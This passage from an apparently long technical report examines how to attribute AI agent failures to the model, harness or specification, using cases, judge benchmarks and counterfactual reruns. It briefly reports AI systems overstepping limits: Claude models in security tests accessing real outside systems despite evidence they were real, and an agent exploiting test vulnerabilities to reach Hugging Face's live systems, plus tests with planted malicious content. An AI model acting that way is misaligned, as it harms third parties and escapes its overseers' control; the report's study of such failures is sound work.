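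The rule also applies no matter how serious the agent's mistake is. Read literally, it treats an agent that retries clumsily after a timeout the same as one that responds to the timeout by deleting a database.

Whether a defect should take precedence over the agent's error depends largely on how the defect contributed. Some defects mislead the agent or make its task impossible. The nine o'clock list gave the agent a false reason to choose order 102, so it makes sense for the stale data to take precedence over a small oversight. Other defects only make a harmful action possible. Amazon's Kiro agent could take a service offline because it had inherited an engineer's access, but that access was not a reason to bypass the sign-off. Giving precedence to the environment in such cases leaves the agent's choice unexplained.

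A reasonable compromise is to assign the repair ticket by Scale AI's rule and record the answer to the fifth question as a second label. This label takes extra time, so reviewers could add it only when the agent did some harm or had visible evidence of the defect.

### Complaints about Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which altered the weights of a model:

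| Change | In force | Effect | Result of the five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Unclear |
| A bug in a cost-saving measure kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools | Harness fault |
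| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell | Specification fault |

The procedure works best on the bug. The harness was supposed to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it did so on every later turn, and the model carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anyone who read only the conversation would have thought the model was forgetful. The judge in Tang and colleagues' study would probably have chosen "context loss", a label that applies whether the model forgot its reasoning or the harness deleted it. The second question requires comparing the model's actual input with the session's history, which would have exposed the fault.

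The prompt line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. The instruction was clear, and asking only whether it was sufficient would miss the fault. It was a specification fault because it had an effect that Anthropic did not want. Nobody could have discovered that effect by reading the prompt, and several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. The effect appeared only when engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

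The lower reasoning effort exposes a weakness in the procedure, because nothing was broken. The harness sent the setting Anthropic had chosen to reduce long delays, and users could change it, though most did not. The answers to the first four questions are therefore yes, and a reviewer who reached the fifth would blame the model for choices it might have made better with more time to think. Anthropic called the setting "the wrong tradeoff", which makes it a management decision, like those at the organisational level of HFACS. Reviewers should record the model's settings along with its input, and check whether the same model does better with different settings.

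The case also shows the limits of looking at one override at a time. The three changes affected different users on different dates, so they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the problems in its own use and tests. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. Grouping overrides by software version, settings and idle time might have been quicker, because a rise in overrides only in sessions that had been idle for an hour would have pointed to the harness before anyone read a trace.

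### The cybersecurity tests

In the Claude Code case, the model seemed at first to be the cause, but the faults were elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the opposite situation. During security tests, Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

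The first and fourth answers are clearly no, because the instructions were false and the environment was not as described. Under Scale AI's rule, the main label would be a non-model fault. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

That conclusion answers the fifth question and is compatible with the other two. The misconfiguration misled the models as well as giving them an opportunity. The more evidence they had that the systems were real, despite what they had been told, the less this excuses them. Disconnecting the tests from the internet would prevent the same incident, but it would not change how the models respond to such evidence elsewhere. A log that allowed only one cause would have omitted either the misconfiguration or the models' response to the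 evidence.

### Attribution by interested parties

Anthropic investigated itself in both cases. It was responsible for both the model and the product, but it still had an interest in which was found at fault, because customers may be more forgiving of a harness bug that engineers have already fixed than of a model that has become worse. Outsiders can partly check its account of the Claude Code problems, since Anthropic published the dates of the changes and users could see whether the agent improved after each fix, but they can't inspect the internal tests. In the cybersecurity case, there was a misconfiguration that Anthropic could have blamed, but it criticised its models anyway. A finding against the investigator's own interest is usually more credible, although readers still rely on Anthropic's account of what the models saw.

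It is harder to agree on the cause when different organisations are responsible for the possible causes. In another incident in 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models exploited vulnerabilities in the company's test environment, then gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was responsible for the agent and the tests, and Hugging Face for the security of its own systems, so each could have emphasised the other's part. The vulnerabilities made the intrusion possible, but they do not by themselves explain why the agent exploited them.

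METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation in August 2026. According to Raj and colleagues, investigators recovered and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what the agent had done in the two environments. They had to go through the record repeatedly, and each time they found evidence they had missed before. An interested party can therefore bias the result without misrepresenting anything, by ending the search once it finds an explanation that suits it. An outside investigator has less reason to stop early but needs access to the same records. The NTSB similarly relies on manufacturers for facts but keeps them out of its analysis.

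Few overrides justify an investigation of this size. For routine cases, a company can at least keep the model's exact input, the tool logs and the configuration, so that someone else can check the first reviewer's conclusion and possibly disagree. It can also ask people from another team to label the cause in a random sample of cases, without telling them which component the first reviewer blamed.

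## Finding the first error in an agent's trace

To decide whether the model chose reasonably, a reviewer first has to find the choice that mattered. The mistake a person notices often repeats one the agent made much earlier, and a trace can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Researchers therefore use language models as judges to search for the first error. These judges have improved quickly since 2025, but even the better methods identify the wrong step about half the time on failures that arose naturally.

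### What the judge has to find

The judge receives the trace of a failed run, usually with the task and sometimes with the correct answer. It has to name the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, define this precisely. Take a failed run of T steps, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the agent continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error. The judge's target, t*, is the earliest of them:

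t* = min { t between 1 and T : correcting step t alone leads to success }

Step accuracy is the share of traces in which the judge names exactly the labelled step. Where several agents work together, researchers also measure agent accuracy, the share in which the judge names the right agent. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because one agent may take many of the steps.

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop on 20 April to take back a kettle. The shop writes dates with the day before the month and gives refunds within 30 days of delivery.

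| Step | What happens | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the order, and the tool returns "delivered 03/04/2026" | None |
| 2 | The agent notes that the kettle arrived on 4 March | Decisive error |
| 3 | The agent retrieves the returns policy: a refund within 30 days, store credit after that | None |
| 4 | The agent calculates that 47 days have passed | Passes the error on |
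| 5 | The agent checks that the customer's account can receive credit | None |
| 6 | The agent issues store credit | Passes the error on |
| 7 | The agent tells the customer that she missed the deadline | Makes the error visible |
| 8 | The supervisor rejects this: "She's entitled to her money back" | Override |

The kettle arrived on 3 April, 17 days earlier, so the customer was entitled to a refund. The supervisor objected to step 7, but the conclusion in that step simply follows from step 2. If the shop responded by telling the agent to be more generous with refunds, the agent would still misread the next date the same way.

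The word "earliest" is necessary because a correct calculation at step 4 or a refund at step 6 would also have made the run succeed. Identifying step 2 as the first error doesn't show which component to repair. If nobody told the agent how the shop writes its dates, the fault is in the specification.

Errors travel further when several agents work together. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact or a misrouted message can spread through later rounds until its origin is hard to recognise.

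The labels used to score judges have weaknesses too. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looked for the earliest step that met a definition of this kind, but they did not rerun the agent to check whether correcting that step would have helped. They also saw suggestions from language models before deciding, which made traces averaging up to 120 steps manageable but may have biased them towards the same mistakes that judges make.

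The task also assumes that one of the agent's steps caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removed 12 of the 100 failures prepared for a test set because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. Removing them makes sense for a test of finding agents' errors, but a team that reviews overrides has to deal with such failures too.

### Who&When and its three methods

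Much of this research began with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents built on GPT-4o. Each run is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The paper that introduced the benchmark tested three ways of using a judge.

The first method gives the judge the whole trace at once. In the kettle example, the judge would see the unwanted store credit and everything that led to it, but would have to pick one step from the entire record.

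In the second method, the judge sees the trace one step at a time, checks whether the latest step contains the mistake, and stops at the first "yes". At step 2, the date would look plausible and would not have caused any harm yet, so the judge could easily continue to step 4 or 6.

In binary search, the third method, the judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half. This takes about three decisions for the seven steps before the override. But if the judge chooses the wrong half at the start, it can't return to the right one.

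The best scores in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step. Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter traces, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. The percentages for the longer traces are consistent with a test set of only 28, so the best and worst models may differ by just four traces.

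The same study raises the possibility that judges' internal activations contain information about the error that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of small open models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, a probe found the faulty step in 48% of the shorter traces, compared with 14% for the best of three prompting methods. The probe was trained on labelled examples that the prompted model never saw, which may explain part of the gap. But the researchers also raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30% by strengthening the connection between the parts that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer.

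### Injected errors in Who&When Pro

Human labels are expensive, and annotators can disagree. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids both problems by creating failures with a known cause. Jin and colleagues replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, injected an error there and let the agent carry on. They kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, which gave them 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks covering text, images and video. *AgenTracer* had earlier used similar fault injection and replay to produce training data for a judge.

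Deng, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud ran the three original methods on both benchmarks, using 300 text traces from the newer one. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, report these results for GLM-5.2, an open model:

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within one step | Who&When Pro: exact step | Who&When Pro: type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 69.7% | 28.0% |
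| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 69.0% | 27.7% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 64.3% | 25.0% |

The results with two other models were similar. A judge that read the whole trace at once found the exact step in 68% to 72% of the Who&When Pro traces, but only 15% to 18% of those in the original benchmark.

Part of this difference comes from the length of the runs. According to Raj and colleagues, runs in the newer benchmark average just 7.5 steps. The injected errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Everything before the error comes from a run that succeeded, so it probably contains few earlier mistakes to distract the judge. In a natural failure, the agent may have made several small mistakes and recovered from all but one. The scoring is also more lenient, because some of the newer traces have more than one acceptable answer. A score of 70% on injected errors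 is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would do on real overrides.

The last column matters more for repairs. Judges found the right step in about 70% of cases but named the right type of error in 28% or less. An engineer who knows only that the error is at step 2 knows where to look, but not whether the agent invented the date, misread it or passed the wrong value to a tool.

The column for answers within one step shows that judges reading the whole trace at once were often off by exactly one step. They may have miscounted, or confused the step that introduced an error with the next one, which used it.

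### Continual Search

The traces in these benchmarks are short enough for a judge to read in full. Records of real agent work are often much longer, and a judge that finds a plausible explanation early may never open the file that contradicts it. Continual Search (Raj et al., September 2026) is designed to keep the judge searching after it finds one.

The judge starts with the benchmark's usual instructions. It reads the record from disk rather than from its prompt, searching files and opening the parts that look relevant. It gives a diagnosis at the end of this first turn.

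The second turn continues the same session, so the judge still has its notes and answer. The new prompt tells it to challenge that answer and look for evidence it has not yet examined. The third and fourth turns repeat this, and the answer after the fourth turn is final. A simple decision tree assembles these prompts from stock sentences, depending on how the benchmark stores its evidence and scores answers. *SAFARI* similarly gives a judge tools to search a trace too long to load at once.

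To test whether the search itself helps, Raj and colleagues ran a control called Passive Continuation. It begins with the same first turn, but later prompts only ask the judge to reconsider and verify its answer.

They also built MegaRCA-Mix, a benchmark with longer records. It contains 50 failed runs with human-labelled root causes and a median size of 286,000 tokens. The runs come from software, research and question-answering tasks. Besides the trace, each record includes settings, system logs, test results and files from the agent's working environment.

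Each score below uses its benchmark's own measure. For MegaRCA-Mix and TRAIL, this is a form of F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's findings that are right) with recall (the share of the real faults that the judge finds). For the other three, it is the share of correct answers. TELBench's traces come from research agents.

| Benchmark and median length | Judge | First reading | After reconsidering | After Continual Search |
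|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix, 286,000 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL, 100,000 | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| TELBench, 39,000 | Opus 4.8 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| AgentRx, 7,200 | Opus 4.8 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
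| Who&When (shorter traces), 2,400 | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

The method helped Opus 4.8 most on the longest records, raising its score from 0.471 to 0.608. Reconsidering without searching barely helped, which suggests that the gain came from the additional evidence the judge found. The judge inspected 70.5% of the relevant files on the first turn and 98.5% by the fourth, compared with 75.6% in the control. Most of the new material was logs and settings rather than the trace itself.

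GPT-5.5 is an exception on MegaRCA-Mix, where it improved just as much when the prompt only told it to reconsider, so the instruction to search may matter less for some models. Some of the other gains are small in absolute terms. The rise from 0.091 to 0.152 on TELBench is two more correct answers out of 33. The result on TRAIL is more reliable, because Raj and colleagues repeated the Opus 4.8 test three more times and Continual Search beat the control each time.

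Using a stronger model did not bring the same improvement. With Continual Search, Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 on TRAIL, while the stronger Fable 5 scored 0.498 and cost more. This suggests that reading more of the record often helps more than using a stronger model as the judge.

The method lowered accuracy on short traces. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.516 to 0.437 on Who&When, a loss of ten correct answers out of 126. Raj and colleagues explain that the judge had already read nearly everything, so the later prompts only pressured it to change its answer. Opus 4.8's results fit this explanation, because its losses were the same whether the prompts asked it to search or only to reconsider. A team could reduce such losses by tracking which files the judge has opened and ending the prompts once it has read them all.

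### Why majority voting did worse

Taking the majority of several independent answers, a common way to make judges more reliable, lowered scores on TRAIL. Going from one reading to four reduced Opus 4.8's score from 0.482 to 0.430 and GPT-5.5's from 0.429 to 0.383. The four readings also cost more than Continual Search.

Voting cancels out random mistakes, but it can't recover evidence that most readings missed. If each reading has a 30% chance of spotting an error, at least three of four readings will find it only about 8% of the time. A vote discards an error found only once, whereas a judge that keeps it in its notes can build on it. The problem is worse on TRAIL, where the judge has to list every error in the trace and many of them may turn up in just one or two readings.

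Combining different models didn't solve the problem. A panel of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 scored 0.431, about the same as one reading by GPT-5.5 and worse than one by Opus 4.8. One possible reason is that models rarely choose the same step. In another study, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the three main judges came from different model families and all marked the same step in only 3 of 57 traces. The two most similar models agreed on 21. When answers are this scattered, the right step often has no majority.

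### Faults outside the agent's steps

Finding the decisive error is useful only if the judge also considers faults that the agent didn't commit. Raj and colleagues tested this on MegaRCA-Mix by checking how many defects in the benchmarks the judge could find, such as failed services, outdated data or a grader that didn't match the instructions.

When the judge, Opus 4.8, had to search further, its recall rose from 0.05 to 0.50, and the whole gain came from the first extra turn. Its precision was 1.00 throughout, so it was right whenever it blamed the benchmark, but it still missed half the defects.

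A specialised auditing program found more of the defects than Continual Search did (83%), but a larger share of its alarms, about half, were false. Their F1 scores, which combine both measures, were close, at 0.67 for Continual Search and 0.63 for the auditor. A company could use a program like the auditor to list suspected defects, then have a more careful judge or an engineer check them.

An ordinary reading of the trace can be even worse at catching faults in the harness. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines the path between a model's tool call and the program that runs, where a wrapper or a shell can change the command. People attributed 56 of 102 failures to this path, but a judge that read the whole trace attributed 97 of the 102 to the model. The judges from Who&When agreed with the human labels hardly better than chance (kappa of at most 0.04), while a procedure that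 checked the path reached 0.77. The judges were at a disadvantage because the trace did not record what each piece of software had received.

One remedy is to let the judge investigate as well as read the trace. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, which can execute code and run tests in an isolated copy of the environment before it decides whether the agent made an error or the task was defective. Human annotators agreed very well on that distinction (kappa 0.929), but all the tasks involved programming, where running a test can often settle the question.

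### Following dependencies with DeFA

Reading more evidence isn't enough for a judge to identify which of several mistakes came first. Deng and colleagues developed DeFA, a method that maps how each step used the results of earlier steps.

It starts with links that follow from the way the agents communicate, such as the one between a tool call and its result. A language model works out the rules for these links from the format of the messages, and an ordinary program applies them to the whole trace. The language model then adds links where one step used the content of another. In the kettle example, step 4 uses the date from step 2 and the policy from step 3. The two kinds of links together form the event dependency graph.

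If the trace is long, DeFA divides it into segments. The model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others, so it can check whether a later step corrected a mistake or relied on it. It lists the steps that may have violated the task's requirements, then traces each suspected violation back to its source and forward to its effects. This produces a second, smaller map called the failure propagation graph. In the kettle example, the graph would run from step 2 through steps 4 and 6 to step 7.

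Finally, the model compares the suspect steps. For each one, it assesses whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether doing so would have made the run succeed. DeFA only predicts this outcome and doesn't rerun the agent to check it.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about films. At step 12 of the trace, one agent retrieved a table of box-office rankings. At step 16, another agent compared the table with a second ranking but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in tenth place, and counted the film below it instead. The answer at step 19 was five shared films, but there were six. The graph linked steps 12, 16 and 19, and comparing the table with the agent's reading of it showed that the data were right and the error began at step 16.

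With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When traces, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods. On Who&When Pro, it found the exact step in 80.3% of traces and named the right type of error in 41.0%. When the researchers removed the links between suspects from the final comparison but kept the same suspects and evidence, accuracy on Who&When fell to 40.2%. This is good evidence that the links help and that DeFA's advantage doesn't come only from making more calls to the model.

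Long traces remain difficult. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. If the model misses a link in the graph, it may follow the error back to the wrong step.

The diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed them into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents from their past runs. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, agents with these instructions scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher than agents whose instructions relied on the system's own diagnoses. A wrong step number may do little harm here if the explanation still contains a useful lesson.

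### Working backwards from a complaint with SIRCA

All of these methods start from a failed task. An override often provides a more specific starting point, because the person may say what they objected to. *SIRCA*, published in November 2026 by Jiang, Lin and colleagues at Huawei, starts from that objection, which makes it the existing method closest to finding the cause of an override. In its example, a user complains at step 21: "The configuration specifies 42. Why did you use 40?"

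The method has four stages. The first turns the trace into numbered steps and pairs each tool call with its result. Every user message after the opening exchange counts as a possible complaint.

In the second stage, a language model picks out the messages containing complaints about something the agent did. For each complaint, it records the problem, the wrong content ("40"), the expected content ("42") and the steps where the error became visible. In the example, the error became visible at step 20, where the agent presented its result. A program then checks that the model's quotations occur in the trace. SIRCA keeps up to five complaints.

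The third stage searches backwards from the complaint and selects earlier steps that share words, numbers, files or tools with it. A language model also picks some steps from the beginning, middle and end of the trace, in case the real cause uses different words. The model then assigns each step a role. Step 5 is the origin of the error because the agent assumed a value of 40 there without checking the configuration. Step 12 passed the error on by reusing the 40 in a calculation. The model can also suggest an action that the agent should have taken but did not.

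SIRCA uses these judgements to build a graph that leads from the suspected steps to the complaint. It gives each step a responsibility score, which in most cases is:

responsibility = (error introduced) × (1 − error inherited) × (strength of the path to the complaint)

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. If the model gives step 5 scores of 0.9 for introducing the error and 0.1 for inheriting it, with a path strength of 0.7, its responsibility is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.7, or about 0.57. If step 12 scores 0.2 for introducing the error and 0.8 for inheriting it, with a path strength of 0.8, its responsibility is about 0.03 (SIRCA's minimum for weak origins would raise this to 0.04). The formula therefore assigns more responsibility to the step that introduced the wrong value.

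In the fourth stage, a language model proposes repairs for up to five of the leading suspects, such as "read the configuration at step 5". SIRCA deletes the steps targeted for repair from the graph, without carrying out the repairs, and calculates how much of the total path strength disappears. A set of repairs qualifies if at least 80% disappears and the model rates the repairs as sufficient to resolve the complaint.

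A drawback of this last calculation is that if SIRCA deletes only step 5, steps 12 and 20 still lead to the complaint. With path strengths of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for steps 5, 12 and 20, the total falls by just 29%. To pass the test, the repairs would have to include step 20, which only displayed the error. SIRCA also prefers sets that cover more of the leading suspects, so it will often name several steps when only one was the origin.

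Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Who&When and on a new set of 50 traces from telecommunications work, such as managing mobile networks. Each of the 50 contains a real complaint and labels for one or more root causes. They compared SIRCA with two of the original Who&When methods, adapted to the task:

| Measure on the 50 telecommunications traces | SIRCA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
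| Traces in which the method names at least one true cause | 47.3% | About 42% |
| Recall (share of the true causes that it names) | 36.4% | About 27% |
| Precision (share of the named steps that are true causes) | 19.6% | 23.2% |
| F1 | 23.3% | About 21% |

SIRCA finds more of the true causes, but four out of five steps it identifies are wrong. In more than half of the traces, it identifies no true cause. The researchers attribute the low precision to their lenient rule for keeping suspected causes. The evaluation used only 50 traces from one industry, so SIRCA's small advantage in F1 may not carry over to other work.

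On Who&When, SIRCA found the exact step in 44.4% of the shorter traces, against about 33% for the best method it was compared with. Averaged across five judge models, its accuracy was 44.0% on the shorter traces and 26.9% on the longer ones. These results are little evidence of how well SIRCA works with real complaints, because Who&When has none. SIRCA instead generated an artificial complaint from the information about the failure. An extra stage then used the correct answer to choose a single step, but a supervisor who has just stopped an agent seldom has that answer.

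### When the complaint is wrong

SIRCA checks that the user made the complaint but not whether the complaint is true. It looks for causes only among the agent's steps and the actions the agent left out, so it cannot report a user's mistake as the root cause.

In the version of the duplicate-order example where the agent correctly chooses order 103, the supervisor, looking at an old page, stops it and writes, "103 isn't one of her orders. Cancel 102." The quotation is genuine, so the complaint passes the check. SIRCA would record "103" as the wrong content and "102" as the expected content, then trace the error back to the step where the agent chose 103. The natural repair, choosing 102, would resolve the complaint but cancel the sister's present. The language model might detect the contradiction if the trace contains a current list of orders, but no stage of the method requires it to check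 for one.

Judges are generally poor at recognising that nothing went wrong. The study in which judges rarely agreed on a step also included ten successful runs as decoys, and judges based on GPT-6 reported a mistake in eight of them. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's older o3 reported mistakes less often, but they also answered "no mistake" for 11 and 13, respectively, of the 47 runs that had failed. Changing the judge may therefore only replace false alarms with missed failures, or the reverse.

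A complaint can also correctly object to an outcome but give the wrong reason. If the supervisor in the kettle example wrote, "You've misread the returns policy", the customer would still deserve her refund, but the complaint would point to step 3, where the agent retrieved the policy correctly. SIRCA's search favours steps that share words with the complaint, so it would probably rank step 3 highly. The wider search for other possible causes might still find the misread date.

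If the real cause was stale data, SIRCA could at best point to the tool call that returned the old list. Because it treats the call and the result as one step, it could not show whether the agent made the wrong request or the tool returned the wrong result. If the supervisor pressed stop without writing anything, SIRCA would have no complaint to trace.

A team could avoid some of these errors by checking that the complaint is true before looking for its cause. In the duplicate-order case, the reviewer would open the live order page and check whether 103 accidentally repeats 101. The check has to use evidence from outside the trace and the complaint, since the agent and the supervisor each had a list of orders and only one was current. If the complaint is false, the reviewer should record a mistaken override and find out why the supervisor's page was out of date.

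## Testing an attribution by rerunning the agent

A true complaint shows that something went wrong, but the cause is still a guess. When a judge blames a step, it predicts that the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently there. Developers can often test that prediction by restoring the agent to the moment before the step, making the change and letting the agent continue. Judges have not done well in such tests so far. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* restarted agents from many points in 47 failed coding runs and measured how often they went on to succeed. It tested some steps because judges had blamed them, and at 67% of those steps the agent's chance of success did not drop.

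### Labels and causes

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Salesforce, November 2026) argues that reading a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Cemri and colleagues found that agents also failed to check results in many successful runs. A judge that reads only failed runs could easily mistake such a lapse for the cause.

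They also give an example from their own work, a large set of safety tests in which attackers had planted malicious content where agents would read it. In 84.9% of the runs where the agent then did something unsafe, it had received the content in a response from an online service, rather than in a local file or its memory. That is close to the share of all test tasks that delivered the content that way, 84.6%. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so there was no clear difference between online services and the other routes.

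The proposed remedy is an executed counterfactual, in which the same agent continues from the same saved state with only the suspected part of its history changed. This seems right for claims about why a particular run failed. Labels are still useful for choosing which experiments to run. Some faults also show up without a rerun. For example, comparing the prompt with the stored conversation can prove that the harness dropped a message, but it can't prove that the missing message changed the result.

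### The but-for test

The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the agent's failure into success. This definition applies the but-for test to an agent's steps. Lawyers often use that test to ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act.

The result depends on what happens after the corrected step, t. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced Who&When, adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this also repairs any later, unrelated mistake, so a step can count as decisive even if correcting it alone would not have helped. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead lets the same agents continue by themselves from the corrected action. Developers can carry out that version, but an agent may choose differently each time, so the result is a change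 in probability:

effect of step t = P(success if step t is corrected) − P(success if step t is unchanged)

Both versions cover only the agents' own actions. To test an instruction, a tool or a database, developers can apply the same formula to that component instead of to a step.

### Two faults at once

The but-for test can mislead when there is more than one fault. Suppose the supervisor's instruction in the duplicate-order example is vague and the lookup tool returns the nine o'clock list. Whether fixing either fault helps depends on how the agent interprets the vague instruction and what a clearer one would contain.

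In the first version, the agent assumes the second order for the same product is the duplicate, wherever it is going. The clearer instruction would be "cancel the later of the two kettles going to her own address". In the second version, the agent compares addresses before it chooses, and the clearer instruction would be "cancel order 103".

| Instruction | List | First version: either fault is enough | Second version: both faults are needed |
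|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Old | Cancels 102 (wrong) | Cancels 102 (wrong) |
| Clear | Old | Cancels 102 (wrong) | Cancels 103 (right) |
| Vague | Current | Cancels 102 (wrong) | Cancels 103 (right) |
| Clear | Current | Cancels 103 (right) | Cancels 103 (right) |

In the first version, neither repair helps by itself, so the but-for test finds no cause, and a developer who tried the repairs one at a time might discard both. In the second version, either repair saves the order, so the test finds two causes. If the log has room for only one cause, the developer will probably record the one whose repair they tried first. Real runs can also have more than one successful repair. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several different changes could each rescue the same failed task.

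### Shapley values and actual causation

A common way to divide responsibility is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each fault raises the probability of failure. If v is the probability of failure with the faults in brackets present, then:

instruction's share = ½ [v(instruction) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(list)]

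In the first version, this is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½. In the second, it is ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½. The list gets the other half in both versions, so the shares are identical, even though the shop must make both repairs in the first version and can choose the cheaper one in the second.

A further calculation, v(both) − v(instruction) − v(list) + v(none), distinguishes the two versions because it gives −1 for the first and +1 for the second. With only two faults, keeping the four results in the table is simpler. Ten suspected faults would have 1,024 combinations, so developers would have to test a sample of them.

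In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define "actual cause" for cases where the but-for test gives the wrong answer. In their example, two fires are approaching a house. Fire A burns it down, but fire B would have done so soon afterwards. The house would have burned without fire A, yet most people would call fire A the cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore ask whether the outcome depends on fire A when certain other circumstances are held fixed.

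Halpern later modified the definition so that an investigator may hold circumstances fixed only at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses this version. Fire B did not actually burn the house. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes fire A, the house survives, so fire A is a cause. Removing fire B makes no difference, because fire A still burns the house.

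The modified definition also distinguishes the two versions of the duplicate order. In the first, the order goes wrong unless both faults change, so the pair is the cause. In the second, each fault is a cause by itself. These causes match the repairs the shop needs, which are to fix both faults in the first version and either one in the second.

Halpern's definition also helps when one fault acts before another. Suppose that nobody stops the agent and it cancels order 102 at 12:30 p.m. A nightly clean-up program that reads the same old list would have cancelled the order at midnight anyway. Under the but-for test, the agent's cancellation is not a cause, because the sister would have lost her kettle either way. Under Halpern's definition it is the cause, because the clean-up program did not in fact cancel the order. The shop should still repair the program, even though it did not cause this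 loss.

These answers depend on which events the investigator includes in the model. Halpern and Pearl accept that something can be a cause in one model and not in another, and they consider this an advantage because people can then argue about which model is better. An investigator whose model omits the state of the database will never find that the database was the cause.

### How to run the test

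An executed counterfactual has four steps:

1. Restore the agent and its environment to the moment before the suspected fault, including the conversation, files, databases and settings.
2. Change one component to what it should have been.
3. Let the same agent continue several times.
4. Continue the same number of times from the same point with nothing changed, and compare the success rates.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this procedure to test how well 13 models diagnose failures in a simulated online shop. Each model read a failed run, then chose one step and a replacement for the agent's action there. The original agent continued from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. Replacements chosen by the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, though its lead over the other models was not statistically significant.

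One task involved compensation for late deliveries. Nine models corrected the agent's email to the customer at step 43. With each correction, four or five of five reruns succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. None of its five reruns succeeded, compared with three of five without the change, so the proposed repair probably made things worse.

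The unchanged runs are essential because agents often recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if any of several proposed replacements leads to success. If each rerun has a 27.7% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of three irrelevant replacements will appear to work about 62% of the time.

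Five runs on each side can detect only large effects. If the change made no difference, a result as lopsided as five successes against one would occur about 2% of the time, but a result as lopsided as three against one about 26% of the time.

A successful change also doesn't prove that the changed component was faulty. Typing "103" saves the order even when the only defect is in the database. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards an effective intervention, which may not address the earliest cause. To test a particular fault, developers should correct that fault without adding hints that help the agent work around it.

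### What to change for each fault

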